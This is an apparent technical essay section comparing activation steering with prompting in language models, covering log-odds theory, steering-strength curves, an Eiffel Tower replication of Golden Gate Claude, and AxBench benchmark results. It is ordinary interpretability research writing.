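A constant shift in log-odds changes probabilities by very different amounts, depending on where they start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subject has a 0.1% chance of appearing in an unrelated answer (log-odds of −6.9) and a 50% chance in a related one (log-odds of 0). Steering then adds the same amount to both log-odds.

| Shift in log-odds | Chance in an unrelated answer | Chance in a related answer |
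|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% |
| +1 | 0.3% | 73% |
| +3 | 2% | 95% |
| +5 | 13% | 99% |
| +7 | 52% | 99.9% |
| +9 | 89% | 99.99% |

A shift of +5 in log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. In an unrelated answer, this raises the probability of the subject from 0.1% to about 13%. In a related answer, the probability is already close to 100%, so steering harder mostly adds the subject to answers where it doesn't belong. This would explain how steering a feature that concerns only a bridge can bring the bridge into recipes and shopping advice.

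The table also explains why the onset can look sudden. The first three units of shift raise the subject's probability in the unrelated answer by 2 percentage points, while the four units from +5 to +9 raise it by 76. Someone who increased the strength in equal steps and read ten unrelated answers at each step would probably see nothing wrong at +3, perhaps one odd answer at +5, and the subject in most answers at +9, even though nothing inside the model had changed abruptly. Testing only on related questions would be worse, because those answers already look fully steered at +3.

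The derivation covers adding a vector. Under the same assumptions, the odds of the subject should depend even less on the question when a feature is clamped. If the log-odds depend only on how strongly the concept is present in the activations, and the clamp fixes that strength, then the log-odds are the same for every input. A clamp corresponding to a log-odds of 2.1 would give an 89% chance in both columns, instead of 89% and 99.99%. A weak clamp could make the subject rarer on questions where it is relevant. In real models, the log-odds would still vary with the input because other features also carry information about the subject.

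Constant shifts may also help explain the goblin mentions. Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies any low probability by nearly the same factor. A change in the prior would therefore produce the parallel rise in creature words that OpenAI saw with and without the Nerdy prompt. Bigelow and colleagues did not study training, so this is only a suggestive match.

### The test on five personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 questions. Each question gives a statement and asks whether the model would say it. The sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. The answer that fits the persona is Yes for half the statements and No for the rest, so a model can't match a persona by agreeing with everything.

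The researchers mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They made steering vectors by subtracting average activations and added them at layer 12, where steering had worked best. They tested 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, and 33 steering strengths, from −10 to 10. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples, each followed by a random question.

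The probability followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^k$, where $N$ is the number of examples. It rose slowly, then quickly, then leveled off near 100%. It also followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength increased within a moderate range. That range was −3 to 3 for the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism sets, and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two.

The two effects added up in log-odds, as the formula requires. Positive steering moved the learning curve to the left, so that the model adopted the persona after fewer examples, and negative steering moved it to the right. Setting $L$ to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

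$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\alpha + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/k}$$

With invented values of $b=-6$, $\gamma=2$ and $k=0.5$, the unsteered model would need 9 examples to reach the halfway point. A steering shift of +2 would reduce that to 4, and a shift of +4 to 1. For topic fixation, this would mean that a prompt and a steering vector, each too weak to have much effect alone, could together push a model past the halfway point.

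The researchers fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $k$ separately for each persona, then predicted results at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. The correlation between predicted and measured crossover points, $N^*$, was 0.97. In other models, the held-out correlations were 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

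A correlation of 0.98 is impressive for a formula with four fitted numbers, but the test was easier than it sounds. Each round held out two or three neighboring steering strengths, so the fit usually included strengths on both sides of the gap. The fit for each persona used 725 averages (25 example counts times 29 strengths), so it left out four of the 33 strengths, presumably the extremes of ±5 and ±10. Many of the remaining averages were near 100%, where the curve is flat and prediction is easy. The correlation was 0.87 on a second group of concepts that the model already favored, including interests in science and music. The theory also does not explain why steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

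For leakage, averaging over questions is a bigger limitation, because the claim that matters most is that steering adds the same amount whether or not a question concerns the subject. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that steering adds about the same amount however many examples come before the question. It did not sort the questions by relevance and estimate a shift for each group, so the equal shifts in the worked example come from the derivation, and nobody has yet confirmed them by this test.

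### What a prompt does to each token

The belief model gives one probability for a whole answer, whereas the subtraction that Heyman and Vandeputte use to measure a prompt's effect gives a separate result for each token $i$:

$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{prompt}} - h_i$$

This definition makes any prompt a form of activation steering, with a different vector at every token. That is true by construction and explains nothing until someone measures the differences. The effect measured for sycophancy was consistently stronger at sentence markers and at places where the answer could turn toward flattery or away from it.

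The difference above includes the prompt's effects in all layers up to the one in question. Heyman and Vandeputte also isolated the contribution of individual layers. In some layers, the prompt contributed almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the user's question. These layers alternated with others where its influence was broad.

Ordinary steering replaces all of this with $\alpha d$, the same vector at every token. That would reproduce a prompt's effect only if two conditions held: the prompt always pushed in one direction, and it always pushed equally hard. The measurements contradict the second condition. Heyman and Vandeputte keep the first as an approximation and let the strength vary, using a method they call Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR):

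$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,d, \qquad \lambda(h_i) = \max\big(0,\; u^\top h_i + g\big)$$

The function $\lambda$ is a gate that takes a weighted sum of the activations at the current token, with learned weights $u$ and a learned constant $g$, and sets negative results to zero. If the gate's value is 0.1 at one word and 3 at the start of a sentence, a strength of 2 adds $0.2d$ at that word and $6d$ at the start of the sentence.

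The researchers trained the gate and the direction on answers that a model wrote under a steering prompt. For personality traits, they discarded answers that were incoherent or did not show the trait, so that PSR would learn from cases where prompting had worked. They then ran the remaining answers through the model without the prompt and adjusted $u$, $g$ and $d$ until the steered activations were as close as possible to the prompted ones. A second version of the training does not match activations and only makes the prompted answers more likely. Either version can steer at one layer or at every layer, with separate parameters for each layer.

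### How well the replacement works

The first benchmark asks whether a model can be steered toward being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. A language model grades how strongly each answer shows the trait, on a scale from 0 to 100. Since stronger steering gives more of the trait but less coherent text, the comparison sets each method's strength so that its answers are as coherent as the prompted ones. These are the average scores for the three traits:

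| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR trained to imitate the prompt, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
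| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When steering at one layer, adding the gate to an otherwise similar constant vector gained 9 to 25 points. But training a constant vector to imitate the prompt had already gained 14 to 28 points over the usual difference of averages, so ordinary steering does poorly partly because of how researchers choose the direction. When steering at every layer, the gate made little difference, and on the smallest model the constant vector did better.

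Later layers may compensate for the uniform effect of a constant steering vector. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the gap between steered and prompted activations as a share of the prompt's effect, so a value of 1 means the steered activations are no closer to the prompted ones than unsteered activations are. The gap rose above 1 at the layer where they added a constant vector, then fell below 1 in later layers, where the activations had begun to show the prompt's uneven pattern. All-layer PSR came much closer to prompting. From layer 10 on, its activations were closer to those under the steering prompt than were the activations under a differently worded prompt for the same trait.

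The gate mattered far more for formatting instructions, such as writing without commas or answering in lowercase. On Gemma-2-9B, the unsteered model met 11.4% of these requirements when the prompt didn't mention them. With training that makes the prompted answers more likely, a constant vector at one layer raised this to 13.4%, one-layer PSR to 66.1% and all-layer PSR to 71.9%. Putting the instruction in the prompt reached 85.7%. Part of the shortfall relative to prompting arises because some instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single direction for "sections" cannot encode. Heyman and Vandeputte also found that PSR could barely imitate the effect of several instruction types on the activations, which suggests that those prompts push the activations in more than one direction.

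AXBENCH comes closest to measuring topic fixation, because its combined score, from 0 to 2, depends on both the concept's presence in the response and the response's relevance to the request. All-layer PSR scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Steering with SAE features scored only 0.151 and 0.191.

PSR beat prompting by including more of the concept, but its answers were less relevant to the request, which matters for leakage. On the smaller model, the grade for including the concept rose from 0.719 with prompting to 1.064 with PSR, while the grade for relevance fell from 1.760 to 1.427. On the larger model, relevance fell from 1.858 to 1.743. The gate was not always responsible for the gains. With steering at one layer of the larger model, a constant vector trained to imitate the prompt scored 0.903, and PSR with the same training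 scored 0.900.

These results support Heyman and Vandeputte's description of prompting, but they don't show that a prompt's uneven effect across tokens keeps its subject out of unrelated answers. The steering prompts were instructions to express a trait or concept throughout, and PSR learned where in an answer such a prompt has its effect. A prompt could act strongly at only five tokens of every answer and still make the model mention the bridge in every one. Measuring a prompt's scope would require comparing its effect on questions where it applies with its effect on questions where it doesn't.

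### From a single word to a whole answer

The belief model was tested on yes-or-no questions, where the answer is one word and no earlier part of it can influence a later part. In a longer answer, each mention of the subject is evidence for mentioning it again. In the worked example, a shift of +5 left the log-odds of mentioning the bridge in the unrelated answer at −1.9, or 13%. If the first mention then added +4, a number chosen only for illustration, the log-odds of another mention would be 2.1, or 89%. A single mention could therefore lead to fixation without any increase in steering strength.

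Zhu and Zhu's results fit this idea. They steered only a short span of tokens, sometimes just one, starting with the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that steering every token gave. The effect can last because later tokens attend to the activations that steering changed and to the text it helped produce. Their experiments don't separate these two causes.

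Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, tested the S-shaped curve in free text. They steered models toward 12 concepts, including mathematics, coding, medicine and traits such as joy. At each strength, they collected 32 answers to each of 12 prompts, and a judge model decided whether each answer contained the concept. The share that did mostly followed the curve, with some exceptions where the most likely next token became a punctuation mark.

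Their theory also arrives at a constant shift, by a different route. It uses a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of word $z$ after texts about the concept, minus its average after other texts. It follows from their definitions that steering changes the probability of each next word to

$$p_\alpha(z \mid T) \;\propto\; p(z \mid T)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

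The log-odds between any two words therefore shift by an amount that depends on the words and the steering strength but not on the text. As the strength increases, most words related to the concept become more likely at first, then less likely as the few words most strongly tied to it take up more of the probability. The S-shaped curve describes the subject as a whole, and the count of one word such as "bridge" could fall while the fixation got worse.

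In free text, evidence from a prompt is harder to model than a constant shift. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, asked a model after each sentence of a story how happy, sad or frightening the story was, and the ratings rose and fell with the plot. They note that the amount of evidence varies enormously with the text, so a smooth term like $\gamma N^k$ can't describe it. Steering still shifted the ratings.

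The same study also gives a reason to doubt the belief model's assumption that the directions for different concepts are nearly perpendicular, so that steering one leaves the others unchanged. In the language model's activations, related emotions were near one another, in a pattern that closely matched the language model's ratings. If two directions of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the derivation implies that a shift of +9 for one concept shifts the other by about +2.7. Steering toward a bridge could then also raise the odds of tunnels or fog, which a search for the word "bridge" would miss.

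### Where the constant shift breaks down

Steered models produce gibberish at high strength, but the belief model's formula has no term for this. Under that formula, more steering should always bring the concept closer to certainty. Bigelow and colleagues found that at large magnitudes the probability of the persona's answer drifted back to 50%, even after long runs of examples. They suggest that a concept may be represented linearly only in part of the activation space.

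Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as steering strength grows without limit, the output depends only on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt. This happens because the model rescales its activations to a standard size before it produces each token. When the steering vector is much larger than everything else, little but its direction remains after rescaling. This could also explain the return to 50%. Yes is the persona's answer to half the statements, so a model that gives the same mix of Yes and No to every statement will match the persona on half of them.

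The constant shift is therefore an approximation for moderate strengths. Golden Gate Claude seems to have been within that range, or not far beyond it, since it still answered questions in fluent sentences. The belief model can describe how often such a model brings up the bridge, but not the strength at which its answers stop being useful.

### An instruction that says "always"

The neat division between evidence and prior becomes less clear when the prompt contains an instruction instead of examples. In Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, an instruction is a piece of text that some tasks make more likely than others. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) writes out the probability of the prompt on this view, with one factor for the instruction and a separate one for the question. For an instruction $i$ and a question $q$, leaving out any examples, the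 log-odds of a concept would be

$$L = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(i \mid c)}{p(i \mid c')} + \log\frac{p(q \mid c)}{p(q \mid c')}$$

The middle term does not depend on the question, so the instruction "Always mention the Golden Gate Bridge" would add the same amount to the log-odds for every question, just as steering does, and the worked example would apply to it unchanged. The sum is the same whether the term is called evidence or part of the prior. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) treats a task description as a prior. The Bayesian account alone therefore gives no reason to expect a prompt to leak less than a steering vector of equal effect.

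On this view, repeating the instruction shouldn't help much. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* assumes that copies of one instruction count as a single observation, because whoever wrote the prompt chose the wording once. Multiple examples do add up, because they differ from one another. But a real model might well respond more strongly to an instruction given twice.

A prompt can do better than a constant shift only if the instruction's effect depends on the question. One simple way to write this is to multiply the instruction's shift by a number $r(q)$, which is 1 when the model treats the instruction as fully applicable and 0 when it ignores it. Suppose an instruction to mention the bridge only in answers about travel has a shift of +9. If $r$ is 0 for a question about lunch, the chance of a bridge stays at 0.1%. If $r$ is 0.2, the chance is about 0.6%. If $r$ is 0.5, it is about 8%,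 or 80 times the original rate, so a strong instruction can noticeably affect unrelated answers even when its shift is halved.

Nguyen and colleagues studied a similar discount in a much simpler setting, where small networks predicted numbers from a linear rule. A description in the prompt pointed to a rule, and during training it was the right one 90% of the time. When no examples were available, the networks gave the description a weight of about 0.88, even in a test where every description was right. The discount came from training, since nothing in the prompt showed whether the description was reliable.

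They also gave pretrained language models descriptions, one in ten of which was irrelevant. The three models they tested with reasoning relied less on a description when the examples contradicted it, so language models can discount part of a prompt when other parts conflict with it. But a question about lunch doesn't contradict an instruction about a bridge. To leave the bridge out, the model has to treat the instruction as irrelevant without any examples that contradict it.

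## The same subject forced by instruction and by feature

The open reproduction of Golden Gate Claude used prompting in one version and feature steering in another to focus Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Eiffel Tower, then put the same questions to both. The prompted version did far better. Prompting had also outperformed steering on AxBench, the benchmark whose grading the experimenters borrowed, in tests of 500 concepts at a time, although newer steering methods have since scored higher than prompting.

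### Two versions of one model

The experimenters looked for an Eiffel Tower feature on Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers share SAE features that can be searched by topic. Published SAEs covered seven of the model's 32 layers, and in these they found 19 features that clearly referred to the tower. They rejected features that seemed to be about Paris in general, towers in general, or fragments of the name such as "iff".

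They began with layer 15, near the middle of the model. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words in the input, and features in late layers tend to be active when the model is about to write particular words, so the middle seemed the best place to find a feature for the idea of the tower. Layer 15 had one clear candidate, whose highest recorded value was 4.77. For the steered version of the model, they added this feature's direction to the activations at layer 15 and used a system prompt that described the model only as a helpful assistant.

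The prompted version ran with unmodified activations. Its system prompt contained the instruction "You must always include a reference to The Eiffel Tower in every response". The reference was required whatever the topic, but it could be indirect as long as a reader would recognize it.

The questions came from Alpaca Eval, a general collection of about 800 instructions that nobody had chosen with towers in mind. The experimenters used half of the collection for tuning and kept the other 400 instructions for the final test, where answers could run to 512 tokens. A judge model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS, gave every answer AxBench's three grades, here for including the tower ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The combined score is their harmonic mean

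$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

with $S = 0$ if any grade is zero. Since the grades are whole numbers, an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2.

### 1.67 against 0.44

The prompted model averaged 1.67 and the steered model 0.44. The experimenters calculated that with 400 answers from each model, a difference of 14% of a standard deviation would be statistically significant. Scores between 0 and 2 can't have a standard deviation much above 1, so a gap of 1.23 is far too large to be noise.

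The steered model's separate grades look less bad. It averaged 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, where the prompted model averaged 1.55. The harmonic mean of those three averages is about 1.0, more than twice the reported 0.44. The difference arises because the experimenters combined the grades for each answer first and averaged afterwards. Two invented answers show how much this can matter:

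| Answer | Tower | Instruction | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, but no tower | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| About the tower, then the same word over and over | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The averages in the bottom row have a harmonic mean of about 1.1, yet neither answer is any good.

The reported average of 0.44 also limits how often steering could have worked. The lowest combined score above zero is 1, so at most 44% of the steered answers scored above zero. At least 56% scored zero because they missed the tower, ignored the instruction or weren't fluent. The experimenters mention elsewhere that about 20% of prompts had a zero. The average would then be 0.8 or higher, so the 20% figure presumably describes the model after their later improvements.

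The prompted model seemed to the experimenters to mention the tower as if to check a box, without working it naturally into the answer. The invented prompted reply about the $10 is similar. But the experimenters didn't measure how naturally the model mentioned the tower, and a differently worded prompt might have produced smoother answers.

The number of times the string "eiffel" appeared had a correlation of only 0.45 with the judge's grade for including the tower, partly because the model could describe a large metal structure in Paris without naming it. The judge also sometimes gave no credit for such descriptions. In one early trial, a steered answer about starting a business never mentioned the tower but seemed vaguely influenced by French food and culture, which a word search would miss.

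### From no effect to a string of letters

To choose the steering strength, the experimenters tried a range of values on 50 questions. At low strengths, the answers were about as relevant and fluent as those of the unsteered model and didn't mention the tower. Then, over a short range, mentions of the tower rose while relevance and fluency fell abruptly. At higher strengths, the mentions stopped because the model wrote strings like "E E E E E".

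The best steering strength was about half the typical size of the activations at layer 15, or about twice the highest value recorded for the feature. Even at that strength, the average scores on the 50 questions were only about 0.75 for the tower, 1.5 for the instruction and 1.0 for fluency.

The useful range of strengths also varied by question. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When the experimenters asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. The constant-shift theory predicts something like this, since the same shift in log-odds will take some questions past the halfway point and leave others short of it.

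Much larger tests have found the same pattern with other concepts. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts each, at many strengths, producing 1.4 million answers. A judge model labeled each answer as understeered (no concept), successful, or oversteered (no longer a coherent answer to the prompt). As strength increased, the share of successful answers rose and then fell. Averaged over all the strengths tested, 11% to 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and method. Those averages include strengths that were plainly too low or too high, but the success rate was low even near the peak.

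For some concepts, the outcome went from understeered to oversteered with hardly anything in between. The width and position of the useful range varied a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. Fan and colleagues got their steering vectors from differences between averages and from trained classifiers, so the narrow range isn't limited to SAE features.

Some features may have no useful range of strengths. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) had a model continue the words "She saw a" while they turned up one feature at a time. At the right strength, a feature for hair produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". At a higher strength, the model repeated the word "hair" to the end. A feature that was active on the word "primary" had no recognizable effect at medium strength. At high strength, it made the model write "school school school", as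 though the previous word had been "primary".

The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues can explain why there is a middle range of steering strengths. In the model, word probabilities rise and then fall as the strength increases, and words unrelated to the concept peak at a lower strength than words related to it. Between the two peaks, the concept's words are still becoming more likely and the probability hasn't yet piled up on a handful of tokens. At much higher strengths it does, which produces output like the string of E's. The position of each peak depends on the preceding text, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adjusting the strength to the prompt.

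An answer's success can often be predicted very early. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on how steering had changed the activations at the first few tokens of each answer. It predicted which of the three outcomes would follow with an F1 score of about 0.7 (1 is perfect) on concepts it hadn't been trained on.

### The unexplained factor of ten

Anthropic clamped the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its observed maximum and still got fluent sentences. Ten times the tower feature's maximum in Llama would be about 48, but values above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The experimenters couldn't explain how Anthropic had clamped its feature so high.

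Claude 3 Sonnet may tolerate stronger steering than Llama, or the bridge feature may have been unusually well suited to steering. Part of the gap could also come from measuring steering strength in multiples of a feature's maximum, which doesn't show how large the added vector is compared with the activations it is added to. In Llama, the typical size of the activations is roughly equal to the layer number, so about 15 at layer 15. The tower feature's maximum is nearly a third of that, so ten times the maximum would be about three times the typical size. If the bridge feature's maximum were only a twentieth of the typical size in Sonnet, ten times the maximum would be half the typical size, the strength that worked best in Llama. Checking this would require measurements of Sonnet's activations, which outsiders don't have.

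### Attempts to improve the steered model

The experimenters then tried to fix the steered model's weaknesses, starting with repetition. In the main test, 27% of the three-token sequences in the steered answers were repeats. To reduce this, they lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, so that the model chose likely tokens more often, and added a mild repetition penalty, which makes each token less likely once it has appeared. The answers became more fluent but still mentioned the tower.

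The penalty changes which tokens are chosen but doesn't reduce the underlying push toward the tower. Wu and colleagues chose not to use such penalties in AxBench, arguing that they don't reflect how people normally use language models. Some of the difference between published steering results may therefore come from generation settings.

Replacing addition with clamping at the same strength made the steered model mention the tower more often without making its answers less relevant or less fluent. This is hard to explain, because clamping never adds more than plain addition does at the same strength.

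The experimenters suggest that other features may counteract the tower feature when addition raises its activation too far, and that clamping prevents or offsets this. They mention steered answers that backtrack, like "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not," but they haven't tested the idea. Addition might instead overshoot once the text is about the tower, producing gibberish in which the subject gets lost, but then clamping should also have improved fluency, and it didn't.

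Steering several features at once helped very little. SAEs often split a concept among several features, each covering slightly different contexts, so the experimenters had expected that steering only one would represent the tower incompletely. They tried two features, then all eight tower features in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23, and used an automated search to find a strength for each. Relevance and fluency rose slightly, mentions of the tower fell slightly, and the combined score barely changed. The eight features may have been redundant. The search may also have missed the best settings because the score being maximized was very noisy.

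*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about combining features. The usual practice is to rank features by how well their activity tracks a behavior and take the top few, but the paper found that this does not select the best ones for steering. Features pointing in nearly the same direction as a trained classifier for the behavior tended to steer about equally well, which suggests adding them to the selection. The Eiffel Tower experimenters chose their features by reading the texts that activated them, so they may have combined the wrong ones.

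### How AxBench compares methods

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025. It uses two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each of the four layers, the researchers drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. For each concept, a steered model answered 10 instructions from Alpaca Eval at each of 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens. The researchers used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for the concept and the other five to compute the score.

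For the prompted version, GPT-4o mini wrote a separate steering prompt for each concept. The researchers told it to make sure the responses referred to the concept even where it "seems out of context." GPT-4o mini was also the judge.

Averaged over the four layers, prompting scored 0.894 out of 2 and adding an SAE feature scored 0.165. Compared concept by concept, with ties counted as half a win, prompting beat the SAE feature 94.5% of the time. Several kinds of fine-tuning scored between 0.615 and 0.741. Adding a difference of averages, which needs labeled examples but no SAE, scored 0.239.

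In one published example, the request is to explain natural selection and the concept is positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The prompted model compared nature to an artist chiseling a sculpture, then gave a sound account of how birds with useful beaks leave more offspring. The model steered with an SAE feature wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success!" and praised the enthusiasm of the attendees. Both answers scored 1 for the concept and 2 for fluency, but the prompted answer scored 2 for relevance and the steered answer scored 1. The combined scores are therefore 1.5 and 1.2. This gap seems small, given that the prompted answer could help a student understand natural selection and the steered answer reviews an invented event.

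The Eiffel Tower model scored 0.44, well above the SAE scores in AxBench, but the two tests used different models and SAEs, and the tower was an easier subject. A person had picked a famous landmark and checked that the feature matched it. The concepts in AxBench include "Layout attributes in a UI design context" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts", which would be awkward to work into most answers. Fan and colleagues wrote their own list of concepts because they found many of AxBench's too specific for a wide range of prompts.

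### The disagreement over clamping

In AxBench, clamping did worse than addition. At layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, clamping scored 0.061 and addition scored 0.151. The gap was smallest at layer 31 of the larger model, where the scores were 0.120 and 0.140. A one-sided clamp, which never lowers the feature, did about as badly as the ordinary one, so the poor scores are unlikely to come from lowering an already active feature.

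Wu and colleagues also noticed that clamping a feature to very small values affected the model in much the same way as clamping it to very large ones. In both cases, the concept appeared more and the answers became less relevant. This is odd because a small clamp should do almost nothing to text on which the feature is inactive.

The formula AxBench gives for clamping may explain this. It subtracts the feature's current value, as usual, but takes that value from the SAE before the step that sets low readings to zero. At that stage the reading can be well below zero, and subtracting a large negative number adds a large positive one. If the code follows the printed formula, a clamp with a target near zero could still push the model hard toward the concept, and by a different amount at every token. That would fit the odd result, and it would mean that AxBench tested a different operation from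 Anthropic's. The printed formula could equally be a simplification in the notation. Without a rerun that uses the feature's actual value, the AxBench scores are weak evidence against clamping. The Eiffel Tower result covers only one feature in one model, so it is weak evidence for clamping.

### Higher scores since January 2025

Later work has challenged AxBench's ranking at both ends. These are combined scores on its concepts for layer 20 of each model:

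| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering Replacement, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| SAE feature, after filtering for effect on output | – | 0.546 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature, added | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| SAE feature, clamped | 0.061 | 0.126 |

Two of the methods now score above prompting on both models. Heyman and Vandeputte trained one, a gated method, to imitate a prompt. The other, HyperSteer, uses a separate network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept and the model's activations. On the smaller model, even a constant vector at every layer scored 0.783 after Heyman and Vandeputte trained it to imitate prompted activations. So steering can produce a subject on demand as reliably as a prompt can, if the vector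 is trained for that purpose, which a single SAE feature is not.

Steering with SAE features has also improved, mainly through better selection. Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench often steered with the wrong features. They distinguish features that respond to words in the input from features that change what the model writes, and find that few features do both. To identify the second kind, they run the model once on the words "In my experience," with the feature turned up, and check how much more likely the words associated with the feature become. When they kept only features that passed a strict threshold, steering scored 0.546 at layer 20 of the larger Gemma and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench.

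That comparison overstates the filter's benefit. Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 in their own run without any filtering, so a good part of the gain came from something else in their setup. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the test, while the prompting score covers all 500 concepts. Even so, the best filtered score is only about half the prompting score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, and improved further on this kind of filter in three models.

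Jørgensen and Hansen attribute low steering scores to wrong feature labels. With a wrong label, steering may work perfectly and still score zero, because the judge checks for the wrong concept. They relabeled features by matching them to the tags on posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With labels from several of the sites, SAE steering performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

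Prompting improved too, probably because the new labels were simpler, and it stayed ahead overall. But the gap between prompting and steering mostly closed on the grade for including the concept, so the remaining difference must lie largely in relevance and fluency. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They also found answers that matched the label but still got a zero for the concept, so judge errors account for some of the low scores.

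How far steering trails prompting also depends on the concept. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) compared the two on 20 concepts, with 100 questions per concept. The best single direction and strength found in a long search matched or beat the average of five prompts for some concepts but scored clearly lower for others.

The newer methods' lead over prompting shrinks or disappears when the scoring includes more of what steering can damage. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, ran 23 methods, including SAE steering, on AxBench's concepts and added tests of other abilities. Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of these had larger side effects overall. SAE steering presumably gained less than 0.1 in the combined score on the smaller Gemma, because it is missing from a results table that leaves out methods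 with smaller gains.

Yang and colleagues also tried two kinds of prompt. Prompts that a language model wrote for each concept raised the concept grade by 0.957 and lowered the relevance grade by 0.111. A fixed instruction with the concept filled in raised the concept grade by 0.765 and lowered the relevance grade by 0.304. The Eiffel Tower prompt was also a fixed, handwritten instruction, so a more carefully written one might have done even better than 1.67.

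### What counts as success

All of these scores are higher when a model brings up the subject everywhere. In the tower test, the model was told to refer to the tower in every response, and in AxBench it was told to include the concept even when it didn't fit the context. The prompted model's score of 1.67 therefore doesn't show whether it could have followed a narrower instruction without bringing up the subject elsewhere. Likewise, if Grok's edited prompt covered unrelated queries, its replies wouldn't show whether Grok could do so.

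A model that mentioned the subject only where it was relevant would fail these tests. Suppose 4 of the 400 questions were related to the Eiffel Tower, and a model answered all 400 flawlessly and mentioned the tower only in those 4. It would score 2 on those four answers and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.02. The steered model scored 0.44, even though many of its answers contained repetitive text.

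Fan and colleagues went further and removed every combination of prompt and concept where the unsteered answer already expressed the concept, so that each success would be an effect of steering. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes many of the questions where the subject belongs. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes AxBench for drawing its prompts from a general collection, and supplies test questions tailored to each concept instead. Such questions can show whether a method expresses a concept where it fits. Measuring leakage would also require questions where the concept doesn't fit, and a score that gives credit for leaving it out.

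The other half of AxBench, which tests detection instead of steering, comes closest to testing relevance. Each method is used to judge from the activations whether a finished text contains a concept. Some texts are deliberately misleading because they use a word associated with the concept in an unrelated sense, such as "bank" in a text about savings when the concept is rivers. Wu and colleagues report the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. A difference of averages scored 0.942 and asking a language model scored 0.929. SAE features scored 0.695 when chosen by their labels and 0.917 when chosen by how well they separated labeled examples.

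The activations therefore contain good information about whether a concept is present, even where a word search would get it wrong. But detecting a concept in a finished text is easier than judging whether it belongs in an answer the model has yet to write. In AxBench, features chosen for better detection steered slightly worse than those chosen by label, with an average score of 0.157 against 0.165.

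None of these studies tested selective application directly. A direct test would give the prompted model a conditional instruction, such as to mention the tower only in answers about travel, and count mentions both when the condition is met and when it isn't. The steered model would need an equivalent, such as a detector that turns the feature on only for travel questions. Comparing a conditional prompt with an unconditional clamp would mostly measure the effect of the condition, not the difference between prompting and steering.

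## Measured side effects on relevance, accuracy and other concepts

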